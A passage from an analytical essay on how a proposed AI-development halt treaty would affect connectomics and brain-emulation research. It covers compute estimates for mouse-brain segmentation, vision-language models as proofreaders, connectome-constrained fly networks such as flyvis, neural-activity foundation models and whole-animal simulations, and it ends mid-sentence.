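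The margin would shrink if inspectors added up related runs, and the draft doesn't specify whether they should. Rieger and colleagues trained at least two full versions of MoGen and several half-length ones to test the design. On the same assumptions, these runs would total slightly more than 10²².

Running a trained network over a whole mouse brain takes much more computation. The original flood-filling design gives a rough estimate. At the resolution of the zebra finch images, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres contains 2.5 × 10¹⁷ voxels. The block advances 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 voxels at a time, so the network has to run at about 10¹⁵ positions. If it has 17 layers with 32 channels each, each position takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, for a total of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is thousands of times the computation of the MoGen training run, and would take sixteen H100s more than 80 years. Developers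 can save a lot of computation by tracing large objects at lower resolution first, but even a tenfold saving would leave eight years of work.

A mouse project would therefore need a large data centre, which the draft treaty would require to be declared and monitored. The limits on training would not apply, because the network's parameters stay fixed while it runs. Inspectors would still have good reason to watch closely, because a thousand H100s that could segment the mouse brain in about 16 months could also train a general AI model past the 10²⁴ ceiling in one month. Monitoring is also easier to accept here than in most emulation work, since images of a dead mouse's brain raise no privacy concerns.

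### General AI models as proofreaders

So far, all the networks have been specialized. A vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, could in principle do a proofreader's job without years of purpose-built development. If connectomics came to depend on such models, a halt would harm it more, because a halt is meant to stop general models from improving.

*ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) first tested this on data from a mouse and a fly. It showed general models pictures of reconstructed pieces from three angles and asked what each piece was, whether two pieces belonged together, and whether a piece wrongly combined several neurons. The best model correctly identified 82% of the mouse pieces, averaged over the categories, compared with 59% for a small image network trained for the task and 25% for guessing. The models also did fairly well at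 repairing splits when choosing between two candidates, with OpenAI's o4-mini right about 80% of the time. They had trouble recognising merges and did worse than human experts overall.

A successor, ConnectomeBench2, added the microscope images themselves and covered four species. Its creators trained a specialist network on it but didn't test any language models. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) did test them. It scored models by balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on "yes" cases and "no" cases, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, the same as chance.

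Three openly available models scored close to chance when they received only the question. Two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored higher, from 57% to 73%, on a smaller set of mouse and fly images. Four worked examples raised the best score to 76%. Training made far more difference. The team used LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small set of added parameters. Afterwards, Google's open Gemma 4 12B reached 95.0% on split errors and 90.9% on merge errors, practically the same as the specialist network's 94.2% and 91.1%.

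General models therefore offer little advantage on familiar species, and the specialists need less computing power. But Gemma was better at finding merge errors in unfamiliar species when Li and colleagues trained models on mouse and fly images and tested them on human and zebrafish tissue. Its accuracy was 77% on human tissue and 83% on zebrafish, against 67% and 75% for the best specialist. The specialists stayed slightly ahead on split errors. The advantage on merges could matter to an emulation project moving from mice to humans, because the project would start with very few proofread human neurons.

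Neither kind of model is accurate enough to replace people. Proofreaders made about three million edits to an earlier map of a female fly's brain, and a model with a 5% error rate would get 150,000 of those wrong. A sensible laboratory would accept only the most confident answers, as Huang and colleagues did with Autoproof. They left the remaining fragments unattached, but a laboratory with enough proofreaders could have them decide the doubtful cases.

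### What a freeze would cost, and what might carry over

On this evidence, freezing general models at their present level would do little harm to connectomics at first. Laboratories would keep the open models they had already downloaded, and adapting one takes very little computing. If each example is about 1,000 tokens (the small units of text or image data a language model processes), one pass through ConnectomeBench2's half a million training examples with a 12-billion-parameter model would take around 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Owners of commercial models could withdraw them, but the adapted open models performed better in Li and colleagues' tests.

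The long-term effect of a halt on connectomics is harder to estimate because the field borrows so much from the rest of AI. MoGen adapts a network built to generate everyday three-dimensional objects, and most of the specialist networks that Li and colleagues tested had first been trained on ordinary photographs. *Probe-EM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retrains SAM 2, a general model that follows objects through video, on images of neurons and treats successive brain slices as video frames. With its suggestions, three annotators worked about a third faster and made fewer mistakes, though each handled only five neurons. During a halt, connectomics would still have all these methods, but new ones would arrive more slowly, and the field has few people of its own to invent replacements.

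Methods first used on brain images have also spread to other kinds of AI. The U-Net, a network that Olaf Ronneberger and colleagues introduced in 2015 for biomedical images, was first tried on electron micrographs of neural tissue. It later became the core of image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In 2016, Januszewski and colleagues presented connectomics as a good place to advance machine perception, partly because the right answers are unambiguous. So a regulator can't assume that segmentation research will never help general AI. But the U-Net is the best example of such a transfer, and it improved how computers process images, an ability quite different from planning or doing research. Flood-filling networks seem to have been used little outside microscopy.

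Proofreading agents deserve more caution. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) describes a model that traces neurons by operating a program on a screen. It moves through the image slices, undoes its mistakes and signals when it has finished, all of which it learned by imitating demonstrations. The model has only 95 million parameters and was fine-tuned on just four A100s. But the same training method could teach an AI to operate almost any office software, and a better version would be useful far beyond brain mapping.

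An exemption for connectomics could be defined by what a network produces. It could permit networks that only label voxels, mark synapses or decide whether two fragments belong together, within the ordinary training limits. That would cover flood-filling networks, PATHFINDER and Autoproof, and it would cover MoGen if a clause for synthetic neurons were added. The exemption could also allow adapting an existing general model to produce the same kinds of output. New methods for training agents to use software would stay under the rules for general AI, even if the software displayed neurons.

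## Fly-brain networks fitted by backpropagation

A connectome can't run as a model until researchers supply its free parameters, which include the strength of each synapse and the speed and resting voltage of each neuron. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, also includes the delay at each synapse. Some modellers give every neuron the same plausible values, but others set the missing values by backpropagation. This trains the brain model itself, whereas a segmentation network is only a tool for making the map. Anyone drafting a halt would have to define when such training stops being neuroscience.

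### How flyvis works

The best-known example is flyvis, a model of the part of the fruit fly's visual system that detects motion. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by 1,513,231 connections. A fly's eye consists of hundreds of nearly identical columns, so the team merged two partial reconstructions into one standard pattern and repeated it 721 times.

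Each neuron i has a voltage Vᵢ, which changes over time according to

τᵢ · dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Rᵢ + eᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

- τᵢ is the time constant. The larger it is, the more slowly the neuron responds.
- Rᵢ is the resting potential. Without any input, the −Vᵢ term pulls the voltage back to this level.
- eᵢ is the light signal, which is zero except in the eye's photoreceptors.
- sᵢⱼ is the signal that arrives from neuron j, summed over all the neurons that connect to i.

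The signal from one neuron to another is

sᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ · σᵢⱼ · Nᵢⱼ · f(Vⱼ)

Here N is the number of synapses from the sending neuron to the receiving neuron in the connectome, and σ is +1 if they excite the receiving neuron and −1 if they inhibit it. f is zero until the sending neuron's voltage passes a threshold, then rises linearly with the voltage. α is the strength of a single synapse, and all connections between the same two cell types share it. Ten synapses from an Mi1 neuron to a T4 neuron therefore always have twice the effect of five, but training sets their strength relative to synapses from other cell types.

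Training fits 734 values: 65 time constants, 65 resting potentials (one cell type has two separately modelled parts) and 604 synapse strengths. The 604 signs and 2,355 synapse counts stay fixed. The team inferred most of the signs from gene activity and guessed a minority.

Lappalainen and colleagues calculate how much each constraint reduces the number of free parameters. If every neuron could connect to every other, a network of this size would have about 2.2 billion. Assuming that all cells of a type behave alike reduces this to 3 million, and allowing only connections between nearby columns reduces it to 385,000. Keeping only the links between cell types that appear in the connectome leaves about 55,000, and using the synapse counts leaves 734. The largest reduction comes from the eye's regularity. A model of mammalian cortex could not rely on regularity as much because, as Mineault points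 out, learning shapes much more of what cortex does. A mouse model fitted this way would probably need far more free parameters for its size.

### Training on an animated film

The team trained flyvis to do what neuroscientists think this circuit does in the fly, rather than fitting it to recordings of neural activity. They used clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film that comes with data on how every point in the picture moves. A small extra network, the decoder, estimates that motion from the activity of 34 cell types. The decoder receives only one instant of activity at a time, so the fly network has to compare past and present. Backpropagation carries the error back through the decoder and every time step of the simulation to the 734 values. The team trained 50 models this way, all with the same wiring, for about 250,000 updates each.

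The researchers then compared the models' activity with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some neurons respond mainly when light increases and others when it decreases, and the median prediction of the 50 models was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was known from experiments. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons respond to motion in particular directions. Among their errors, a cell type called Tm4 reacted the wrong way to brief flashes in the best group of models.

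Both the wiring and the training contributed to the model's predictions. With the full connectome but random free parameters, the model still predicted which cells prefer light or dark, but it did poorly on direction selectivity. Models trained with only the connections between cell types, not the detailed wiring, predicted neural activity poorly. *The (Butter)fly Dream* (Niimi, 2026) also reports a benefit from training. A simple classifier received flyvis's responses to short film clips and had to detect clips in which two neighbouring frames had been swapped. It scored 0.73 with trained models and 0.54 with untrained ones, where 0.5 is chance. Niimi doesn't credit the connectome for this result and did not compare flyvis with networks wired differently.

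### Fly wiring trained on human tasks

*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, October 2026), by a Korean team, trains a network with the male fly's wiring on tasks that no fly performs. Each of the network's 25,582,938 connections has its own trainable value, which starts as a random number. The synapse counts determine only whether a connection exists. The model leaves out whether a synapse excites or inhibits, so training sets both the sign and the strength of each connection.

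The first task was adding two whole numbers whose sum is at most 100. Of the 5,151 such problems, the team trained the network on 3,584 and tested it on 792 others. They kept a + b and b + a in the same set, so the network could not solve a test problem by recalling its reverse from training. The digits enter through fixed groups of neurons, the network runs for 64 steps, and the most active of 101 output groups gives the answer.

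To test whether the fly's wiring mattered, the team also trained rewired networks. The rewiring program picks two connections, a→b and c→d, and swaps their targets to make a→d and c→b. Each neuron keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing connections, but its partners change. After five swaps per connection, less than 0.6% of the original connections remained.

Networks with the real wiring averaged 92.8% on the test problems over four runs, and the rewired networks averaged 67.9% over eight. Scores with the real wiring ranged widely, from 78.8% to 99.1%, but even the worst run beat the best rewired run, which scored 72.5%.

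The second task used a vocabulary of 100 words. The network received signals through the fly's leg sensors, such as strong pressure on one leg followed by weak movement on another, and had to prefer the description with the events in the right order. The real wiring scored 61.6% and the rewired networks 44.2%, compared with about 17% for chance. The team then tried 20 more rewirings with one arrangement of inputs and outputs. The best of these scored 58.9%, compared with 71.4% for the real wiring.

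Another October paper, *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2026), restricted training more tightly. It multiplied each measured synapse count by a trainable gain between −1 and 1, so training could weaken a connection or reverse its sign but could not make it stronger than its synapse count. The model passed images from a simulated eye through the wiring of a whole fly brain, and a single trained unit computed the answer from the activity of the neurons that flies use for memory and decisions.

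The network with the real wiring told blue from yellow with 92% accuracy before any training of its connections. Its accuracy was only 64% at telling circles from stars. At picking the colour with more dots, its accuracy was 64% when one colour had one and a half times as many dots as the other, and 85% when it had five times as many.

Here the freely rewired network outperformed the fly's, scoring 70% on shapes. Correig-Fraga and colleagues attribute this to long-distance connections, which spread signals quickly but would take up energy and space in a real animal. They conclude that the fly's wiring performs best among networks with the same wiring cost. But a randomised network pruned to the same total wiring length also outperformed it. The fly's wiring did better only than two controls that matched both its total length and its mix of short and long connections, so the results support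 a narrower claim. The team made just one network of each kind, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Where brain modelling becomes AI training

All three models use backpropagation and a real connectome, and all three learn tasks. They differ in how much the measurements restrict the training.

| | flyvis | Bounded gains | Addition network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted values | 734 | One per connection | 25.6 million, one per connection |
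| Measured values in the equations | 2,959 signs and synapse counts | One synapse count per connection | None, apart from which connections exist |
| Fitted values per measured value | About 0.25 | About 1 | No measured strengths to compare |
| Training goal | Estimating motion, as flies do | Colour, shape and number, partly based on fly experiments | Addition, and separately a small language task |
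| Test of success | Match with recordings from flies | Task scores | Task scores |
| Effect of less faithful wiring | Worse predictions of recordings | Better or worse scores, depending on the method | Much worse scores |

By the ratio of fitted to measured values, flyvis is the closest to a brain model and the addition network is the closest to ordinary AI. The addition network has about 7,000 trainable values for every training problem, and only its pattern of connections comes from the fly. But the ratio depends heavily on what one counts. The decoder in flyvis has 7,427 fitted values, ten times as many as the fly part, and including it raises the ratio from 0.25 to about 2.8. For the addition network, one could argue that knowing which of nearly 28 billion possible pairs of neurons connect amounts to an enormous number of measurements.

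The training goal doesn't separate the models cleanly either. Estimating motion in films is a standard computer vision problem, and someone who read only flyvis's training program would take it for an AI project. Its scientific purpose becomes clear after training, when the team compares individual simulated neurons with recordings. Cho and colleagues made no such comparison, so their network could add perfectly even if it worked nothing like a fly's brain.

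The most surprising result is how differently the networks depended on the real wiring. Scrambling it lowered the addition network's performance by 25 percentage points, while the bounded-gains model, which follows the measurements more closely, did better on shapes with free rewiring. Mineault says "the connectome is beside the point" in the fly demonstrations that went viral in September 2026, some of which backpropagated through the connectome. That is reasonable to suspect of any network with this many trainable values, but it does not fit the addition network. A project can therefore depend strongly on a real connectome and still be AI training in every other respect.

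Computing limits would not help tell them apart. Training one flyvis model took roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and one addition run took at most about 4 × 10¹⁵, counting two operations per connection at each step and tripling that to include backpropagation. Both are less than a millionth of the 10²² FLOP at which the draft treaty starts to require approval.

Of the three, flyvis has the best claim to an exemption for brain models, and that claim depends on its internal workings resembling the fly's.

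### What FlyHack found

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested whether flyvis explains how flies see motion, partly with illusions. Flies see a moving pattern as going backwards if its light and dark parts swap at every step. Between one and 46 of the 50 flyvis models showed this reversal, depending on the pattern's width and speed. Ordinary convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, also showed it at some speeds after training on the same film. Flies also turn when they see certain motionless gradients of brightness. Dhawan had predicted that at least 35 flyvis models would respond as flies do, but none did so for both versions of the pattern.

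Other tests examined the mechanism. Silencing T4 and T5, the fly's main motion detectors, destroyed most of the tested motion estimates in 40 models, but two still passed. The silencing also removed eight of the decoder's 34 inputs, which may have caused part of the damage. Dhawan then searched for small groups of cell types that could keep T4 and T5 tuned to direction while the other types were silent. The search succeeded in 25 of the 50 models, which needed between three and 15 cell types in addition to a common core. One type, Mi1, appeared in every successful group, but the rest varied.

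The 50 models share their wiring and were trained on the same task, but they solve it differently. Many also fail to match the fly's biology. Each T4 and T5 subtype in a fly prefers one of four directions, and only 190 of the 400 preferences in the 50 models came within 45 degrees of the right one. Guessing would give about 100. Lappalainen and colleagues had already found that such mistakes barely increase the task error. Models in which one T4 subtype correctly preferred upward motion had an average error of 5.297, compared with 5.316 for models in which it preferred downward motion.

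This is a serious problem for emulation, which has to reproduce the causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. But a few recordings could do much to fix it. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the models with the correct preference in that one subtype, two of the cell types that feed it were also modelled correctly.

FlyHack also shows why such models are useful to science. In a large AI model, researchers usually use gradients to estimate how much a connection matters, because testing each one would take too long. Dhawan could test all 604 classes of connection in flyvis and compare the results with the estimates. The correlation was 0.87 when the estimate, like the test, was for replacing a connection's signal with an average, but only 0.13 when the estimate was for removing the signal. This finding may help people who study how AI models work internally, and it does not make any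 model more capable.

### Whether the wiring gives an advantage

If fly wiring made better AI, a halt would have to treat these models as capability research. Cho and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that fly wiring might do so. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides more. They trained a network with the wiring of a whole fly brain to steer a simulated fly body. In the fastest turns, its heading was off by 8.3 degrees on average, compared with 13.6 for a rewired network and 13.9 for an ordinary one. The network with the real wiring also had the smallest error at every other speed they tested.

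However, both comparisons with ordinary networks were uneven. Jin and colleagues' ordinary network had more parameters than their fly network but only 2,048 hidden units, while the fly network had one unit for every neuron in the brain. Cho and colleagues tested an ordinary network only on the language task. It had about as many trainable values as their fly network but 5,058 units, compared with the fly network's 166,700. It scored 8.7%, well below chance, so it had hardly learned the task.

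The rewired networks are a fairer comparison because they are the same size. They suggest that something in the fly's wiring helps, though the benefit may have little to do with how a fly's brain works. Jin and colleagues treat the chemicals glutamate and histamine as exciting the receiving neuron, while Lappalainen and colleagues treat both as quieting it. The two choices can't both be right for the same synapses, yet Jin and colleagues' network walked and flew well.

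Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found that flyvis's wiring seemed to have an advantage, but traced this to an unfair test. After five training steps, the real wiring had an error of 0.51 and a random network 0.70, but both had started from values trained on the real wiring. When both started from scratch, the difference almost vanished. Rewired networks that kept each neuron's number of connections also matched the real one.

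This is weaker evidence against the wiring than it looks. Dhiman stopped training after at most ten steps, when the networks may have learned almost nothing. Their errors were about 0.52, and a network that always output zero would get 0.5 if the score averages over the two coordinates of the direction. The rewiring also made only 250,000 exchanges among 1.5 million connections, so at least two-thirds of the connections stayed where they were.

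A stronger objection comes from *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which flyvis's first author co-wrote. The study tested several networks on predicting whether an approaching object would hit the viewer, and then disturbed the images. One control had flyvis's neuron equation and links between cell types, but no synapse counts, signs or wiring between individual cells. It withstood most disturbances better than flyvis did.

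flyvis was much cheaper to run. It needed about a quarter of that control's computation and roughly 150,000 times less than RAFT, a standard network for estimating motion. But when the team pruned the control to the same number of connections as flyvis, it became just as cheap and gave about as much robustness for its computation, or more. The saving therefore seems to come from having few connections, which an engineer can arrange without a fly. The pruned control did have about 1.5 million trainable values to flyvis's 734, and the team trained only one network of each design, so this doesn't settle the matter. Dhawan's results point the same way, however. It took about twice as much deliberate interference to fool flyvis as to fool a convolutional network with equally many parameters, but larger convolutional networks nearly closed the gap.

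Fly wiring has outperformed scrambled wiring on several tasks, but none of these studies has shown it outperforming a well-tuned ordinary network of similar size. On present evidence, a halt could allow models like flyvis with little risk to its purpose. The addition network is no more dangerous today, but follow-up work on it could be. In the male fly, 30% of connections have a partner running in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5% after rewiring. Cho and colleagues have not yet tested random networks that keep this feature. If this feature explains the fly's advantage, AI developers could build it into their own networks without using fly data.

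## Foundation models trained on recordings of neural activity

flyvis starts from a wiring diagram and fits a few hundred missing values. A foundation model of neural activity needs no wiring at all. Researchers record thousands of neurons in many animals and train one large network to predict the recordings. The name comes from AI, where a foundation model is a large network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses.

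### The mouse visual cortex model

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the main example, a model of the mouse visual cortex. The researchers recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 awake mice that watched video clips and could run on a treadmill. They trained the part of the model that all mice share on data from eight of these mice, with about 66,000 neurons and more than 900 minutes of recordings.

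The network has four parts:

- The **perspective** part uses the position of the pupil to work out how the screen looks from the mouse's eye.
- The **modulation** part turns running speed and pupil size into an estimate of how alert the mouse is.
- The **core** does most of the computation. It passes the video through convolutions and then through recurrent units, which keep a memory of earlier frames. Its output is 512 numbers, or features, for each place in the visual field.
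- The **readout** gives each neuron a position in the visual field and its own 512 weights.

The predicted response of a neuron is

r = exp(h · w + b)

where h is the list of features at the neuron's position, w is its list of weights and b is a constant. Backpropagation adjusts all four parts together to reduce

E = Σ (r − y log r)

where y is the recorded activity and the sum runs over all neurons and moments. Each term is smallest when r equals y.

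To model a new mouse, the team freezes the core and fits only the other three parts. The core has already learned what mouse visual neurons have in common, so the new recording is needed only to fit what is specific to that animal.

### How well it predicts

A neuron responds differently each time a mouse sees the same clip, so even a perfect model could not predict every response. Wang and colleagues therefore average the responses over repeats, correlate the average with the model's prediction, and divide by the highest correlation that the remaining noise allows, which would give a perfect model a score of 1.

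With the shared core, the median neuron scored above 0.65 in all four test mice with less than 30 minutes of recordings from each new mouse watching video. Models trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour. The advantage also held for stimuli not used to train any part of the model, including still photographs, flashing dots and drifting striped patches. On the striped patches, models with the shared core scored above 0.55 with 16 minutes of recordings made during ordinary video, while the single-mouse models again needed more than an hour.

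The team also repeated some classic experiments on the model. Many visual neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle. For the 43% of neurons with a reasonably clear preference, the angle found in the model typically differed by 7 degrees from the angle measured in the animal.

### Links to the wiring

The recordings that matter most for emulation come from another mouse, studied in the MICrONS project. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex, then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. They could record each part for only about 42 minutes on average before they had to cut up the brain. The shared core raised the median scores for these recordings from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76. Researchers can now show this model new stimuli long after the mouse's death.

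Each neuron's 512 readout weights also carry information about its anatomy, although the network was not trained on anatomical data. A simple classifier using only the weights identified which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. It identified the correct cell type out of 11 with 32% accuracy, against 9% for guessing. Image quality could explain some of the cell-type result, since both vary with depth, but the weights still helped after the team accounted for depth. In a companion study, the weights helped predict which neurons connect, even after accounting for how close their fibres were. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used a foundation model with the same wiring data and found that neurons tend to tolerate more variation in an image than the neurons that send signals to them.

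These are statistical tendencies across thousands of cells. A classifier that gets two in three cell types wrong can't fill in a particular neuron's missing properties, but it could narrow the range a modeller has to search.

### Forecasting a whole fish brain

The mouse model covers about a thousandth of a mouse's neurons. The closest thing to a whole-brain test is the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark (*ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025), built from a two-hour recording of one larval fish. The recording covers 71,721 neurons, imaged about once a second while the fish responded to nine kinds of visual scene, one of which appears only in the test. A model receives either four or 256 frames of activity and has to predict the next 32, or about half a minute. The score is the average error per neuron.

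Most models did better than repeating each neuron's recent average. But when they had only four frames of input, fewer than half of the runs predicted the last frame better than a lookup table of the fish's usual response to the stimulus. Among the models that used a separate activity trace for each neuron, those that could combine information across neurons did not clearly outperform those that could not. The best model on short inputs, however, was a U-Net with 18 million weights, which works on the video directly and can therefore use the activity of many neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that this approach has no simulated body and does not model how the scene drives the neurons or how the neurons move the tail.

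According to *Aster* (2026), the U-Net trained for 36 hours on 16 A100 chips. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for MoGen, that is about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a fortieth of the draft treaty's lower threshold. Aster, an AI system that writes and tests its own programs, matched the U-Net's one-step score using 190 times less computing. An agent that can design better networks for fish data could probably design them for other data too, so a halt might restrict the agent even if it allowed the fish model.

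Lueckmann and colleagues are also mapping the wiring of the same fish. Once they finish, modellers can test whether a connectome improves the forecasts.

### The largest models of 2026

*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) scaled up the mouse work to 2.3 million recorded neurons from 73 animals. Its network can predict neurons' activity from the video, from other neurons or from past activity, and can also infer the mouse's behaviour. The largest version has 1.1 billion parameters, but 779 million of them only identify particular neurons, recording sessions and animals.

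The predictions kept improving with more data but soon stopped improving with more parameters. Enlarging the main network from 80 million to 300 million parameters left the forecasting score at 0.25 and lowered the average behaviour score from 0.77 to 0.76. These scores are raw correlations on single trials, so they look much worse than Wang and colleagues' scores. Language models have generally kept improving as they grew because text is plentiful, whereas brain recordings are scarce.

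The largest version trained on up to 80 H100s, five times as many as the draft treaty would let a laboratory keep without declaring them. Its total FLOP was probably much less of a problem. The main stack of layers needs about 8 × 10¹² FLOP for each two-second sample, so 250,000 training steps would take roughly 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP if each chip processed one sample at a time. Each chip would have had to process dozens of samples at a time for the total to reach 10²² FLOP.

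Models of the human brain work with much coarser data. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a model built at Meta that predicts functional MRI scans, which track blood flow. The team trained it on 452 hours of scans from 25 people watching films or listening to stories, and tested it on 695 others. On the cleanest test data, its predictions correlated with the group's average response at nearly 0.4, twice as well as the typical person's own scan did. But each of its 20,484 points on the cortex covers hundreds of thousands of neurons. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that the original tests did not cover some of the best-established facts about sensory cortex, such as the orderly map of the visual field.

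Networks trained on recordings from electrodes have been smaller. *iBrain* (Chen, Wang and Yue, 2026) combined 3,950 hours of recordings from electrodes on or in the brain with 3,209 hours of spikes, and trained a six-layer transformer on eight GPUs. *PRiSE-EEG* (2026) used up to 28,000 hours of EEG, which measures electrical activity through the scalp. Doubling the model's size raised its accuracy on an emotion-recognition test by only about 0.7 percentage points. Evidence conflicts on whether larger EEG models perform better. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models tend to rank higher over 58 datasets, but in *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026) a network with 2,000 parameters came second overall.

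### Why these models are hard to classify

The measures that separated flyvis from the addition network lead to opposite conclusions about foundation models. Judged by the share of their values that are fitted, these models are ordinary AI. Wang and colleagues fit about 515 values per neuron, or 34 million for the eight mice, not counting the core, and take none of them from a wiring diagram. Convolutions, recurrent units and transformers are standard in AI, so the draft treaty's whitelist would probably include them. TRIBE v2 goes further by running its films and stories through existing AI models, including Meta's language model Llama.

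These models' training goal, though, is closer to neuroscience than that of flyvis, which was trained to estimate motion. Wang and colleagues' network was trained only to predict the activity of real neurons.

Wang and colleagues' model still isn't an emulation, because it doesn't reproduce the brain's parts. Its simulated neurons are outputs of the core and have no effect on one another, so deleting one changes nothing elsewhere. In a mouse, or in flyvis, silencing a cell changes the activity of the cells it feeds. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) similarly criticizes this model and TRIBE v2 for predicting activity without explaining how receptors, or the balance of excitation and inhibition, produce it.

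Emulation projects may need such models anyway. A team building a mechanistic model of the MICrONS tissue can no longer experiment on the mouse, but it can use the foundation model to predict how each neuron would have responded, then adjust the mechanistic model's free parameters to match. The team would risk copying the foundation model's mistakes. A correlation of 0.58 to 0.76 means that the foundation model accounts for only about 34% to 58% of the predictable variation in a typical neuron's responses. It is useful for rejecting bad emulations, but agreement with it would be weak evidence that an emulation is right.

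### Using brain data to improve AI

Researchers can also use these predictions to train an AI system. In *Learning from Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Zhe Li and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the activity of mouse neurons and used it to estimate how similarly a mouse's visual cortex responds to any two pictures. They then trained an image classifier with a penalty when its own measure of similarity differed from these estimates. The classifier did as well on clean pictures as one trained without the penalty, and considerably better on noisy ones. It was also more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause a mistake.

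Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) measured a larger effect in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*. They replaced the first layers of a standard image classifier with fixed filters based on published measurements of monkey neurons, and added noise like that of real neurons. Accuracy under adversarial attack rose from 16% to 51%. Accuracy on images with ordinary damage, such as blur or bad weather, rose only from 39% to 40%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 76% to 72%.

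The benefit may have little to do with the brain's deeper workings. In a 2023 follow-up, Zhe Li and colleagues traced part of it to a preference for coarse detail over fine detail, and found that blurring the images beforehand, which requires no mouse recordings, also protected a classifier. Larger AI models don't seem to need brain-like representations either. Willeke and colleagues cite work in which vision models behaved more like people as they got larger, while their match to recorded neurons levelled off.

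There is some evidence outside vision. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) fine-tuned speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories and reported consistent improvements on several language tasks. Language skills are closer than vision to the abilities that a halt is meant to keep from improving.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that this kind of transfer could make AI safer. People cope with unfamiliar situations far better than most AI, so an AI that represents the world as people do might fail less often and in ways people can anticipate. Training AI on brain data is one of several approaches they propose.

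The objection is that this is still capability research. Resistance to noise makes a vision system safer in a car, but it also makes the system more useful in commercial products and weapons. Supporters of brain modelling often present such gains as a reason to fund it. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, suggests drawing on evolution for "general purpose algorithmic development", and *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes a working model of the human brain as a likely source of new architectural principles.

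On current evidence, training general AI on brain data offers little safety benefit and poses little danger. Both would probably grow together, because brain data that gave a general AI human-like judgement would also make it more capable. A halt could reasonably permit networks that only predict neural activity or an animal's behaviour, and treat the use of brain data to train any other AI as capability research that needs a licence. The second rule would be hard to enforce once a model is public, as TRIBE v2 already is.

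Such a rule would not cover engineering methods. To train OmniMouse, Willeke and colleagues wrote software that divides the work efficiently among many chips. The same method set a record in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and so made general AI slightly cheaper without using any brain data.

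## Whole-animal models: worm, fly and mouse

Some groups have connected a model of a nervous system to a simulated body, so that what the body touches or tastes affects the neurons, and the neurons affect what the body does next. Because these models look much more like living animals than networks that only predict recordings of neural activity, they are easy to overrate.

### The worm

OpenWorm, a volunteer project, set out to recreate the roundworm *C. elegans* in software. One of the project's long-term goals, according to Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues (2015) in *The OpenWorm Project*, was to reproduce the behaviour of an ordinary worm in a variety of environments. The project's 2018 overview, *OpenWorm*, describes two main parts: Sibernetic, which simulates the body moving through fluid or gel, and c302, which generates the nervous system. c302 can build the same network from simple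 or detailed neurons. This is useful because, as Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) acknowledged in *c302*, nobody had yet determined how much detail the worm's behaviour requires.

Lei Ma's group at Peking University published a newer model, BAAIWorm, in December 2024. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* links to the model's public code. BAAIWorm's neurons have realistic shapes, and each is divided into several electrical compartments. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive substance, much as a real one does. But the model has only 136 neurons, those involved in sensing and movement, according to an extract from the paper on the Lifeboat Foundation's website. That is fewer than half of the worm's neurons. The model's synapses also don't change while it runs.

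Nearly 40 years after the first worm connectome, nobody has emulated a worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. Deng wants to add to it the chemical signature of each connection and images of the whole animal's activity while it behaves.

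Even models this small interest AI developers. A 2026 review, *From small brains to smart machines*, presents a model of a worm's brain, body and environment as a template for artificial networks with few parameters, for uses such as robot navigation.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fly models that attracted so much attention in 2026 mostly descend from a very simple one. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of an adult female's brain with no training. Two equations describe every neuron i:

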